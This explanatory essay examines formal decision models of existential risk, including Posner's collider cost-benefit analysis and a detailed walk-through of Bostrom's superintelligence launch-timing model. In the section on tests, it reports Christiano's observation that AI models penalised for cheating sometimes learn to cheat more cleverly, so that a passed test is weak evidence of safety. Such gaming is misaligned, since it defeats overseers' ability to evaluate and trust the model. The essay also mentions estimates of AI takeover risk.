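# Formal decision models and existential risk: guidance or rationalisation?

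## What a decision model is and what the dispute is about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in roughly this way in *Existential Risks* (2002). The definition covers a disaster that permanently stunts the survivors' future, but not a terrible war from which civilisation later recovers. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are among the usual candidates. The exact definition is still unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. Anyone estimating the probability of such a catastrophe needs an answer, because otherwise two people may be estimating the probabilities of different events.

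Some technologies that carry an existential risk also promise great benefits, so somebody has to decide whether and when to go ahead with them. A formal decision model is one way to reason about that choice. The modeller lists the available actions, assigns probabilities and values to their possible outcomes, and applies a rule to pick an action. Philosophers and economists have used such models to argue both for and against risky technologies. Defenders of the practice think it exposes bad reasoning, while critics think it makes opinions the modeller already held look scientific.

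### The parts of a model

In a theory published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage treated a decision as something that can be set out in a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of going for a walk when it might rain. Each row is an act, either taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. Each column is a state of the world that the walker cannot control, either rain or no rain. Each cell holds an outcome, such as a miserable wet stroll. Together, the rows form the action set, which contains the actions the decision-maker can choose between in the model.

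To choose a row from the table, the modeller needs a probability for each column, a number for the value of each cell, and a rule. Under the standard rule, maximising expected utility, the modeller multiplies the value of each cell by the probability of its column, adds up the results for each row, and chooses the row with the highest total.

In a small example, a government can launch a technology or wait. The technology is dangerous with probability p and benign with probability 1 − p.

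| | Dangerous (p) | Benign (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 6 | 3 |

Launching a dangerous technology brings catastrophe, which scores 0. Launching a benign one brings the full benefit, 10. Waiting scores 6 if the technology was dangerous, because the disaster does not happen, and only 3 if it was benign, because people have gone without the benefits for nothing. The expected utilities are:

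- Launch: 0 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 10p
- Wait: 6 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 + 3p

Launching scores higher than waiting when 10 − 10p is greater than 3 + 3p, which means when p, the probability of catastrophe, is below 7/13, or about 54%. This figure is the acceptable-risk threshold. A government that put the probability at 20% would score launching at 8 and waiting at 3.6. At 70%, the scores would be 3 and 5.1, and it would wait.

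The threshold depends on only two differences in the table. Launching is 7 points better than waiting if the technology is benign and 6 points worse if it is dangerous, so the threshold is 7/(7 + 6), or about 0.54. Doubling every value or adding a hundred to each would not change the threshold, because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, tied scores like the 6 to choices between gambles. On their reading, a 6 for having waited out a dangerous technology means that the government is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome in the table and a 40% chance of catastrophe. The score therefore includes a judgement about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

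The probability can also be hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a lottery, where the chances are known, with a mountaineer's decision whether to try for a summit. The mountaineer may have good weather records but must still judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day. A government facing a technology that nobody has ever launched does not even have records.

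### From Posner to the economics of AI

Governments already use a version of this reasoning that measures outcomes in money. According to Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, cost-benefit analysis plays a substantial part in American rules on car safety and air quality but has largely not been applied to catastrophic risk, for reasons that have more to do with procedure than with method.

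Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, tried to close that gap in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He set out to analyse four dangers (asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism) within one cost-benefit framework. Superintelligent machines also appear in the book, but Posner set them aside as decades away, according to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book. In a lecture drawn from the same work, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Resources for the Future), he discussed how analysts must modify the conventional method to handle such cases.

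Bostrom came to the subject from moral philosophy. His 2002 paper supplied the vocabulary and a rule of action called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. Bostrom (2013) returned to the rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and argued that it gives strong guidance on how to act. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley later went back to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*.

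Growth economists have since built models in which AI brings both prosperity and danger. Charles Jones published one in 2024, as did Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, and Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner published another in 2025. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner treated growth and existential risk more generally in 2026. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models when to launch superintelligence, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models how regulators might slow AI development.

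### Why write the model down?

Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who pictures how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. An official who calls a technology too dangerous to launch has in mind a rough probability of catastrophe and rough values for the possible outcomes. Once these are written down, an opponent can challenge a particular number and ask for the reasons behind it.

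With the table, each side also has to fill in the cell it would rather leave blank. Someone who wants to wait has to say what would be lost by waiting if the technology turns out benign, and someone who wants to launch has to score the catastrophe. Parson, who rejects much of Posner's analysis, still credits it with a "salutary discipline", because it makes people ask what society gets from a particle collider and what sort of risk the collider imposes. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, makes a similar case. Leigh grants that nobody can specify the probability of extinction the way an insurer would, but argues that economists who abandoned cost-benefit analysis for that reason would lose a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss.

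Other people can also change an input and run the model again. Gan's paper, for example, makes this easy. Gan sorts the inputs into judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), assumed functional forms, illustrative parameters and fitted values. Gan warns that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates" and provides a companion web page that runs the model in a browser. A reader who finds the borrowed 75% probability of catastrophe absurd can still use the paper, because Gan also reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5%.

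### Why distrust it?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability carries no authority by itself. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, as p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable, became more prominent in public debate. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, any sensible reader would ask for the evidence. But most probabilities people meet come from a tested method, such as insurance tables, so they extend the same trust to a number that is only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". A government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number owes them an explanation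 of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is none to give.

The other half of the complaint is that a modeller with some latitude can get almost any answer. Posner's treatment of the particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, shows how little latitude is needed. The feared accident was a chain reaction that would turn the Earth into a small, dense ball of "strange" matter, which most physicists thought vanishingly unlikely. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year and the cost of destroying the Earth at $600 trillion. The second figure values 12 billion lives, half of them future ones, at only $50,000 each. The first two results below are in Parson's review, and the other two follow from changes to the inputs that Parson discusses.

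| Inputs | Net value of running the collider |
|---|---|
| Benefits and costs only, no risk of catastrophe | +$400 million |
| Add Posner's risk, 1 in 10 million a year | −$100 million |
| Use a CERN team's upper bound, 1 in 500 million a year | about +$390 million |
| Keep that bound, value lives 100 times higher | about −$600 million |

The sign changes from each row to the next, and someone could defend each row in good faith. Parson concludes that the calculation helps frame the question but not answer it. On this view, the real disagreement is between people who prize restraint and people who prize expanding knowledge, and an estimate of material benefits does not address it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the newer models of AI indispensable but raises a related objection, that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of a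 good life unspecified.

### Three different charges

People who dislike these models tend to run several accusations together, and an answer to one is often no answer to another.

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the evidence behind its inputs allows. Reporting the threshold in the small example as 53.8% would be false precision if the 6 and the 3 were rough guesses. We can judge how much precision is justified by how widely competent estimates vary and how well the method behind them has performed. For the collider, a second team, at Brookhaven itself, gave upper bounds on the risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, depending on its assumptions. With a range that wide, a reader learns very little from a single figure for the machine's net value.

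Another accusation is that one contestable input determines the output, so the rest of the model makes no difference. Sensitivity analysis settles this by changing the inputs to see how far the conclusion moves. Suppose somebody scores catastrophe at −100 instead of 0 because they think extinction is far worse than the table allows. Waiting now beats launching by 106 points in the dangerous column, and the threshold drops from 54% to 7/113, about 6%. Two people could therefore get opposite advice from the same p, even if each is sure of their own value for extinction.

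The gravest charge is rationalisation, that the modeller chose the inputs because they support a conclusion already held. Parson suspects that if numbers entered a decision to restrict research like the collider's at all, they would be "constructed after the fact" to legitimise a choice made on other grounds. Sensitivity analysis cannot establish this charge, because an input can dominate even an honestly built model. The history of the work is relevant evidence, specifically whether the modeller fixed the inputs before seeing the result, whether the debatable choices all favour the same conclusion, and whether the modeller treats like cases alike.

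Posner's book shows how easily a poorly justified choice can be mistaken for rationalisation. Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, and Parson finds none of the three reasons given for this "remotely persuasive". But the cut lowered the estimated cost of catastrophes, and so worked against Posner's own conclusion that society should do more to prevent them. The climate chapter looks worse, because it rejects one economist's estimates of climate damage as too low, then recommends a substantial emissions tax without mentioning the matching estimates of what cutting emissions would cost. A charge of rationalisation needs this kind of unevenness, but haste would explain it just as well, and Parson finds signs of haste throughout the book. Narayanan and Kapoor say expressly that they do not think forecasters intend to mislead, although they think the numbers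 are misleading anyway.

### Three uses

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. The most ambitious use is to prescribe an action, such as launching because launching ranks highest in the model. That requires the list of actions, the values, the probabilities and the decision rule all to be sound. Even keen modellers hesitate to go this far, and Bostrom writes that the 2026 timing analysis does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations.

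A model can also show which disagreements matter. In the Launch/Wait example, someone who puts the danger at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% don't need to argue about p, because both should launch. If their estimates were 40% and 60%, the disagreement would affect the decision. Gan's paper gives a less obvious example. Gan examines how productive safety research must be before a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The answer stays the same when the overall probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 5%, partly because Gan lowers the cap along with the risk. Still, for this question the parties would do better to argue about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

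The most modest use of a decision model is to check an argument for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes standard decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether a person's beliefs are reasonable or their desires appropriate. It can still expose inconsistencies. Many people would say that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Likewise, someone who accepts all four values in the example, puts the danger at 20% and insists on waiting must change a value or the probability, reject the expected-utility rule, or drop the assumption that launching and waiting are the only choices, and the arithmetic does not determine which.

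The charges affect these uses to different degrees. False precision does most harm to a prescription, especially near the threshold, where a few points either way reverse the advice. An input that fixes the output also defeats a prescription, but finding one is useful to anyone looking for the source of a disagreement. Invented numbers are no objection to a consistency check, so long as the person whose beliefs are being checked supplied them. Rationalisation can affect all three uses, because whoever draws up the table also decides which of an opponent's beliefs go into it.

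## How the list of options changes the advice: one model followed through

The choice of which options to include in a decision model can matter more than any of its numbers. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for example, works through one decision four times, each time with a longer list of actions. When the only choices are to launch superintelligent AI today or never, launching scores higher at any probability of extinction below 97%. If the decision-maker can also pick a later date, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching today is best only if the risk is already below about 19%.

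Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is best compared to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. He wrote the paper to counter several writers' comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. Without an operation, the heart patient may have some months left, with a small daily chance of dying that adds up. Surgery could kill the patient, but if it goes well it brings many more years in better health. In his view everyone alive is in the patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades. A patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, and most of the paper is about how long to wait.

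The comparison depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or who will exist regardless of what anyone chooses. Bostrom adopts this view for the analysis but does not endorse it as the whole of ethics. Much of the criticism of the paper has been about that decision.

### Now or never

The first version has two rows. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining life is:

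- Launch now: (1 − x) × 1,400 years
- Never launch: 40 years

Launching wins when 1 − x is greater than 40/1,400, which means when x is below about 97%.

The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and success adds just 20 years, for a total of 60. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is could thus have thresholds of 33% and 97% because they disagree about how much superintelligence could extend life.

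*‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, said that on the paper's logic a launch would be mathematically justifiable even if AI destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. That is accurate for the two-row table, and the article also explains that the paper does not recommend an immediate launch. But a 97% risk is only the point at which launching today is as good as never launching. A patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still do far better by waiting a year for a safer one.

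### Choosing a date

In the second version the decision-maker picks a launch date, t years from now. Bostrom describes mortality with a hazard rate, which is the chance of dying per unit of time for someone still alive. The rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The probability that a launch goes catastrophically wrong starts at p₀ and falls with safety research to p(t) = p₀e^(−rt) at date t. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105.

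Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, differentiate E(t):

E′(t) = e^(−m₀t) × [1 − m₀/m₁ + (m₀ + r) × p(t)/m₁]

While the bracket is positive, waiting longer adds to expected life. It reaches zero when

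p(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and solving for t gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best date is today.

The starting risk p₀ does not appear in the condition for launching. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about the pace of safety research should therefore launch at the same level of risk, though the pessimist waits longer to reach it. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who starts at a 50% risk waits 9.4 years, someone who starts at 95% waits 15.5, and both launch at about 19%. The table shows how the pace of research changes the answer for a starting risk of 50%. All the waits except the first are Bostrom's figures, rounded, and the last two columns follow from the formulas.

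| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 700 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,230 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 years |

The longest wait in the table goes with a middling pace of research. With each year of delay, about 2.5% of the people who would otherwise have reached the launch die before it. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, which is too small to justify the deaths. If research halves the risk every year, the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which easily outweighs the deaths. But after four years only about 3% of risk remains, and halving it again would save fewer people than would die during another year of waiting. If research removes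 10% of the risk a year, the gains are modest, but they outweigh the deaths for nine years.

Bostrom's full table covers starting risks from 1% to 99% and yearly reductions from 0% to 99%. Most of the waits are under ten years, and at a starting risk of 1% the answer is nearly always to launch at once. The entry for a starting risk of 95% and a 1% yearly reduction looks like a misprint, because it gives 14.3 years, the same as a neighbouring cell, while the formula gives about 31.

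The 2.5% hazard is a bigger concern than the misprint. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of a world population of some 8 billion. A constant hazard of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but too many early deaths, because most people die late in life. This affects the advice, since the launch condition depends on the death rate around the launch date, not on the average lifespan. A rate of 1% would partly allow for the ageing of people now alive. With that rate and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the formula gives a wait of about 17 years and a launch at 8% risk, instead of 9.4 years and 19%.

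Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, uses the same kind of rule for a quite different purpose. It weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Waiting is better as long as r × p/(1 − p) is greater than that hazard, where p is the launch risk and r is the proportional rate at which it falls each year. Bostrom's condition is almost identical, but its hazard is a person's own chance of dying in a given year. If the background risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, the best time to launch under Binder's rule would be when the launch risk had fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 50% and falling by 10% a year, the risk would take about 38 years to reach that level.

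### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

So far every year of life has counted equally, regardless of when it comes or how good it is. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The table applies the changes cumulatively, row by row, to a case with a starting risk of 50%.

| Assumption added | 1% yearly reduction | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
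| Discount future years at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years without one to about 18. The long life is now worth less than twice the short one, down from 35 times as much. The now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%, and a decision-maker facing a 50% risk has much more reason to wait.

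Making life after the launch twice as good brings the launch date forward again, but only up to a point. With a 10% yearly reduction, the wait falls from 6.7 years to 4.1 if life becomes ten times as good, and to about 3.6 if it becomes infinitely good. When life after the launch is that good, the years before it hardly count, and the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching it. Some wait remains because a few years of safety research improve that chance by more than ordinary deaths reduce it.

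The effect of the discount rate also depends on the quality of life after the launch. If quality stays the same, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.

The last row deals with people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ, which sets how fast extra life loses value as one has more of it. The middle setting of 0.26 comes from studies in health economics. At that setting, doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse the coin flip. With a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the extra caution adds 1.7 years to the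 wait and lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%.

Bostrom concludes that changes like these shift the dates without overturning the basic result. This holds in the 50% column, where the wait stays between three and four years. In the 1% column, however, the wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. A government that believed safety research was rapid could ignore most of the argument about discount rates, but if it thought the research was barely working, that argument would almost entirely determine its launch date.

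A single date also hides a conflict between people. In the undiscounted model with a 10% yearly reduction, a person with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, and a person with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date is generally earlier for the old, the sick and the poor than for people who are healthy and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to bring the date forward.

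### A pause after the capability exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so the third version splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, where AGI means roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and deployment at scale.

Bostrom separates the phases because safety research may go faster in Phase 2. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can study AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" that fades as researchers use up the easier ideas, and models it as a schedule. The last column shows how a risk of 50% at the start of the pause changes under that schedule.

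| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at end of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 20% (15%) |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | falls slowly |

Bostrom then works out the best pause for each combination of eight scenarios and seven starting risks. Launching as soon as AGI is ready is best in 12 of the 56 cases, and some pause is better in the other 44. From these results the paper concludes that a pause of months or a few years is often optimal.

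But the lengths of those pauses come largely from the schedule. In 32 of the 44 cases, the best pause lasts exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when stages 2a, 2b and 2c end. Bostrom suggests that the first burst might last "weeks to months" and the next stage around a year. These are reasonable guesses about something that has never happened. If safety gains come quickly and then slow down, it makes sense to end the pause around the time they slow down. The model supports that conclusion, but it gives no independent reason to think the slowdown will come after 1.3 years.

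The best length for the pause also depends on how many people are dying in the meantime. If AGI is ready now and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If AI-enabled weapons or wars doubled the death rate, the best pause would drop to 2.6 years. If medical advances had already brought mortality down to the level expected after a launch, the best pause would rise to 18 years, or to nearly 34 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

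Bostrom next allows the decision-maker to shorten Phase 1 as well. If AGI is five years away by default, safety research is cutting risk by 5% a year and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 entirely, have AGI now, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The best plan is the same if AGI is 20 years away. This is because the model assumes that skipping Phase 1 loses only the slow safety progress that researchers would have made during it. The windfall is just as large however quickly developers build AGI, and a system built in a rush starts out no more dangerous than the same system would be today.

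Gan looks more closely at when a pause does most good, keeping its length and the share of effort that goes to safety fixed and changing only its date. A later pause gives researchers stronger models, which can make safety research more productive, and leaves less further development to make their findings out of date. But Gan's model also has a risk of catastrophe in every month of development, so an earlier pause has the advantage of protecting the months between the earlier and later dates. An earlier pause has no such advantage in Bostrom's model, because AI cannot cause a catastrophe there before the launch, although the paper does consider that systems close to AGI might raise ordinary death rates.

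### Letting tests decide

The fourth version drops two assumptions made in the first three, that the decision-maker knows the risk and that they fix the launch date in advance. When AGI becomes available, its true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, the decision-maker revises the probabilities of the seven values and either launches or keeps waiting.

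Mathematicians call this a partially observed Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker chooses an action, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that action and the present situation. The decision-maker cannot see the whole situation and has to infer part of it from imperfect signals. Bostrom solves the problem backwards from the last possible date to the present, in steps of about 18 days. The solution is a policy that gives the best action for every combination of date and beliefs.

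The first test comes a little over two months into the pause, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the decision-maker's estimate drops to about 24%, because safe systems are much more likely to pass than dangerous ones. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%. Unlike a fixed launch date, the policy leads to a later launch, on average, when the true starting risk is higher. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and stage 2c cuts risk by 5% a year, the average launch comes after 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1%, and after 8.9 years if it was 99%.

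Tests can lead to either more caution or less. In the scenario just described, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk, because the decision-maker no longer holds back systems that keep passing the tests. Expected utility rises in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the imagined tests being infrequent and insensitive.

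The tests in the decision model may also be more reliable than real ones. A dangerous system in the model fails in proportion to its danger and never behaves well just because someone is watching. In the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that when developers penalise AI models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A pass from such a system would be weaker evidence of safety than the decision model assumes. Bostrom raises a different worry, that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

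### When nobody controls the date

All four versions assume a single decision-maker who can set the launch date. Near the end of the paper, under the heading "Theory of second best", Bostrom drops this assumption. In economics, the theory of second best holds that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others can make matters worse. Nobody fully controls when AGI arrives, the people with some influence want different things, and an attempt to improve the timing could easily worsen it.

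Bostrom compares three ways a pause might come about. In the first, the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so there is little danger of it becoming permanent. But Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead, and puts whatever lead exists at a few months.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also outlive its usefulness, become a formality, or push the work into military programmes if it exempted national security. A pause that officials introduced for technical reasons would be easier to end than one that a mass movement against AI had forced on a government. Rules that allowed deployment once a system met a safety standard might be better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

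An international ban with inspections would close the military loophole but create new problems. If it worked everywhere, development would stop in every country, and the ban might never end. If it did not, the work would move to secret programmes and to the least cooperative countries. Bostrom views a smaller measure more favourably, such as an agreement between the United States and China to halt large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

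These actions differ in length, side effects and likelihood of happening, yet the earlier models treat them all as the same number of years. If they were separate rows, a three-month pause by one company and a six-year global ban would each need its own probabilities and values. Bostrom does not attempt this, and he repeats at the end of the paper that the analysis supports no particular policy.

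The passage is still lopsided. It lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, from driving research underground to discrediting people who warned of a danger that did not appear. It briefly mentions that such campaigns might also do some good, such as by attracting money to safety research. It has no such list for policies that speed up AI, even though the models often favour speeding up and the argument from second best applies equally to those policies.

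### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom denies that the paper supports any policy, then immediately offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for anyone who wants a practical upshot anyway. It means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it. The abstract also presents the slogan as the best strategy "for many parameter settings". After it there is a warning about badly implemented pauses, but none about badly implemented haste.

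The slogan's advice to slow down at the end is better supported than its advice to hurry at the start. Slowing down follows from the assumption that safety research will go fastest once the real system exists, which Bostrom argues for. Hurrying comes from the calculation in which the decision-maker can shorten Phase 1 at will. But Bostrom writes elsewhere that the length of Phase 1 may be hard to influence, and that small changes to the pause probably matter more than similar changes to Phase 1.

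Bostrom's formulas also show what happens if a world follows only half of the advice. In the scenario used here, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 50%, and safety research cuts risk by 5% a year until then. The scores below use the paper's middle settings for discounting and risk aversion, with life twice as good after the launch. A score of 0 represents immediate extinction, and 100 represents the best of the four paths.

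| Path | Launch | Risk at launch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then pause for 1.3 years | in 1.3 years | 26% | 100 |
| Normal pace, then pause for 1.3 years | in 6.3 years | 20% | 97 |
| Normal pace, no pause | in 5 years | 39% | 81 |
| Hurry, no pause | now | 50% | 69 |

Hurrying gains 3 points if the pause takes place and loses 12 if it does not. If the pause is equally likely to fall through at either speed, the normal pace is better once that likelihood passes about 22%. A developer acting alone could not count on the path in the top row, because a lead of a few months might cover the first burst of safety research but not the full 1.3 years. The first half of the slogan therefore goes beyond the limit Bostrom set. In this scenario, it is good advice only for someone fairly confident that the pause will happen, and the models contain no estimate of how likely the pause is.

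Some readers have taken the paper as a case for speed despite its disclaimer. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom counts it as an argument for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another reader, commenting on the version Bostrom posted online, predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" as vague support for acceleration, then fall back on the narrow technical result when challenged. Bostrom replied that this was plausible. The online version is a little more guarded than the PDF. In it, Bostrom opens by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says it is "plausible", rather than "clear" as in the PDF, that people alive today would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon.

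Christiano draws the opposite practical conclusion from a similar level of risk. He thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would bring something like an even chance of an AI takeover, and that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down again later, when it matters most. Bostrom would save the pause for the end, when it should add the most safety. A late pause is always available in the models, but Christiano doubts that it will be possible unless people first take the time to prepare for it.

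## Options that models leave out

A model can include an option that may not exist in practice, such as Bostrom's late pause. It can also leave out something the decision-maker could do, and the omission can determine the advice before anyone debates the numbers.

Suppose the government in the Launch/Wait example can also give up 1 point to find out, before acting, whether its technology is dangerous or benign. If the technology is dangerous, the government waits and gets 6 − 1 = 5. If it is benign, the government launches and gets 10 − 1 = 9.

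| | Dangerous (p) | Benign (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p |
| Wait | 6 | 3 | 3 + 3p |
| Learn first | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4p |

Launching is now best only when 10 − 10p is greater than 9 − 4p, or when p is below 1/6 (about 17%). Waiting without learning is best only when p is above 6/7 (about 86%). Between those values, the government should learn first.

If the table lists only launching and waiting, a government that puts the danger at 20% should launch and one that puts it at 70% should wait. If a third row for learning first is added, both should learn first, even though neither has changed its estimate of the danger or the value it places on any outcome. Sensitivity analysis on the two-row table cannot reveal this, because changing the numbers can only switch the answer between launching and waiting.

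The width of the middle range depends on how many points learning subtracts and how good the information is. If learning subtracts 2 points, it is best between 33% and 71%, and if it subtracts more than about 3.2, it is never best. If it subtracts 1 point but the test misses half of all dangerous technologies, learning is best between 33% and 60%.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, base a policy on this third row. The regulator first either allows an algorithm's immediate release or requires a trial in a restricted setting, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. They find that taxing developers for the harm they cause works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each expects.

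### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general principle in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain now but will be known by the second period. Write B₁ for benefits in the first period, B₂ for benefits in the second, 1 for developed and 0 for preserved. E stands for the expected value. The two choices are worth:

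- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]
- Preserve now, decide later: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

The second line contains the average benefit of whichever choice turns out better, because the planner will know the benefits before choosing. Someone who fixes the whole plan today would instead use max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}, the higher of the two choices' average benefits. This figure is never higher than the first and is usually lower. The difference is the option value of preserving the land.

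The "Learn first" row follows from the same subtraction. At a 20% danger, a government that chooses after learning gets 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2 before paying for the information. A government that chooses before learning gets 8. The option value is therefore 1.2, so a price of 1 is just worth paying. At a 50% danger, the option value is 3.

Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this substitution.

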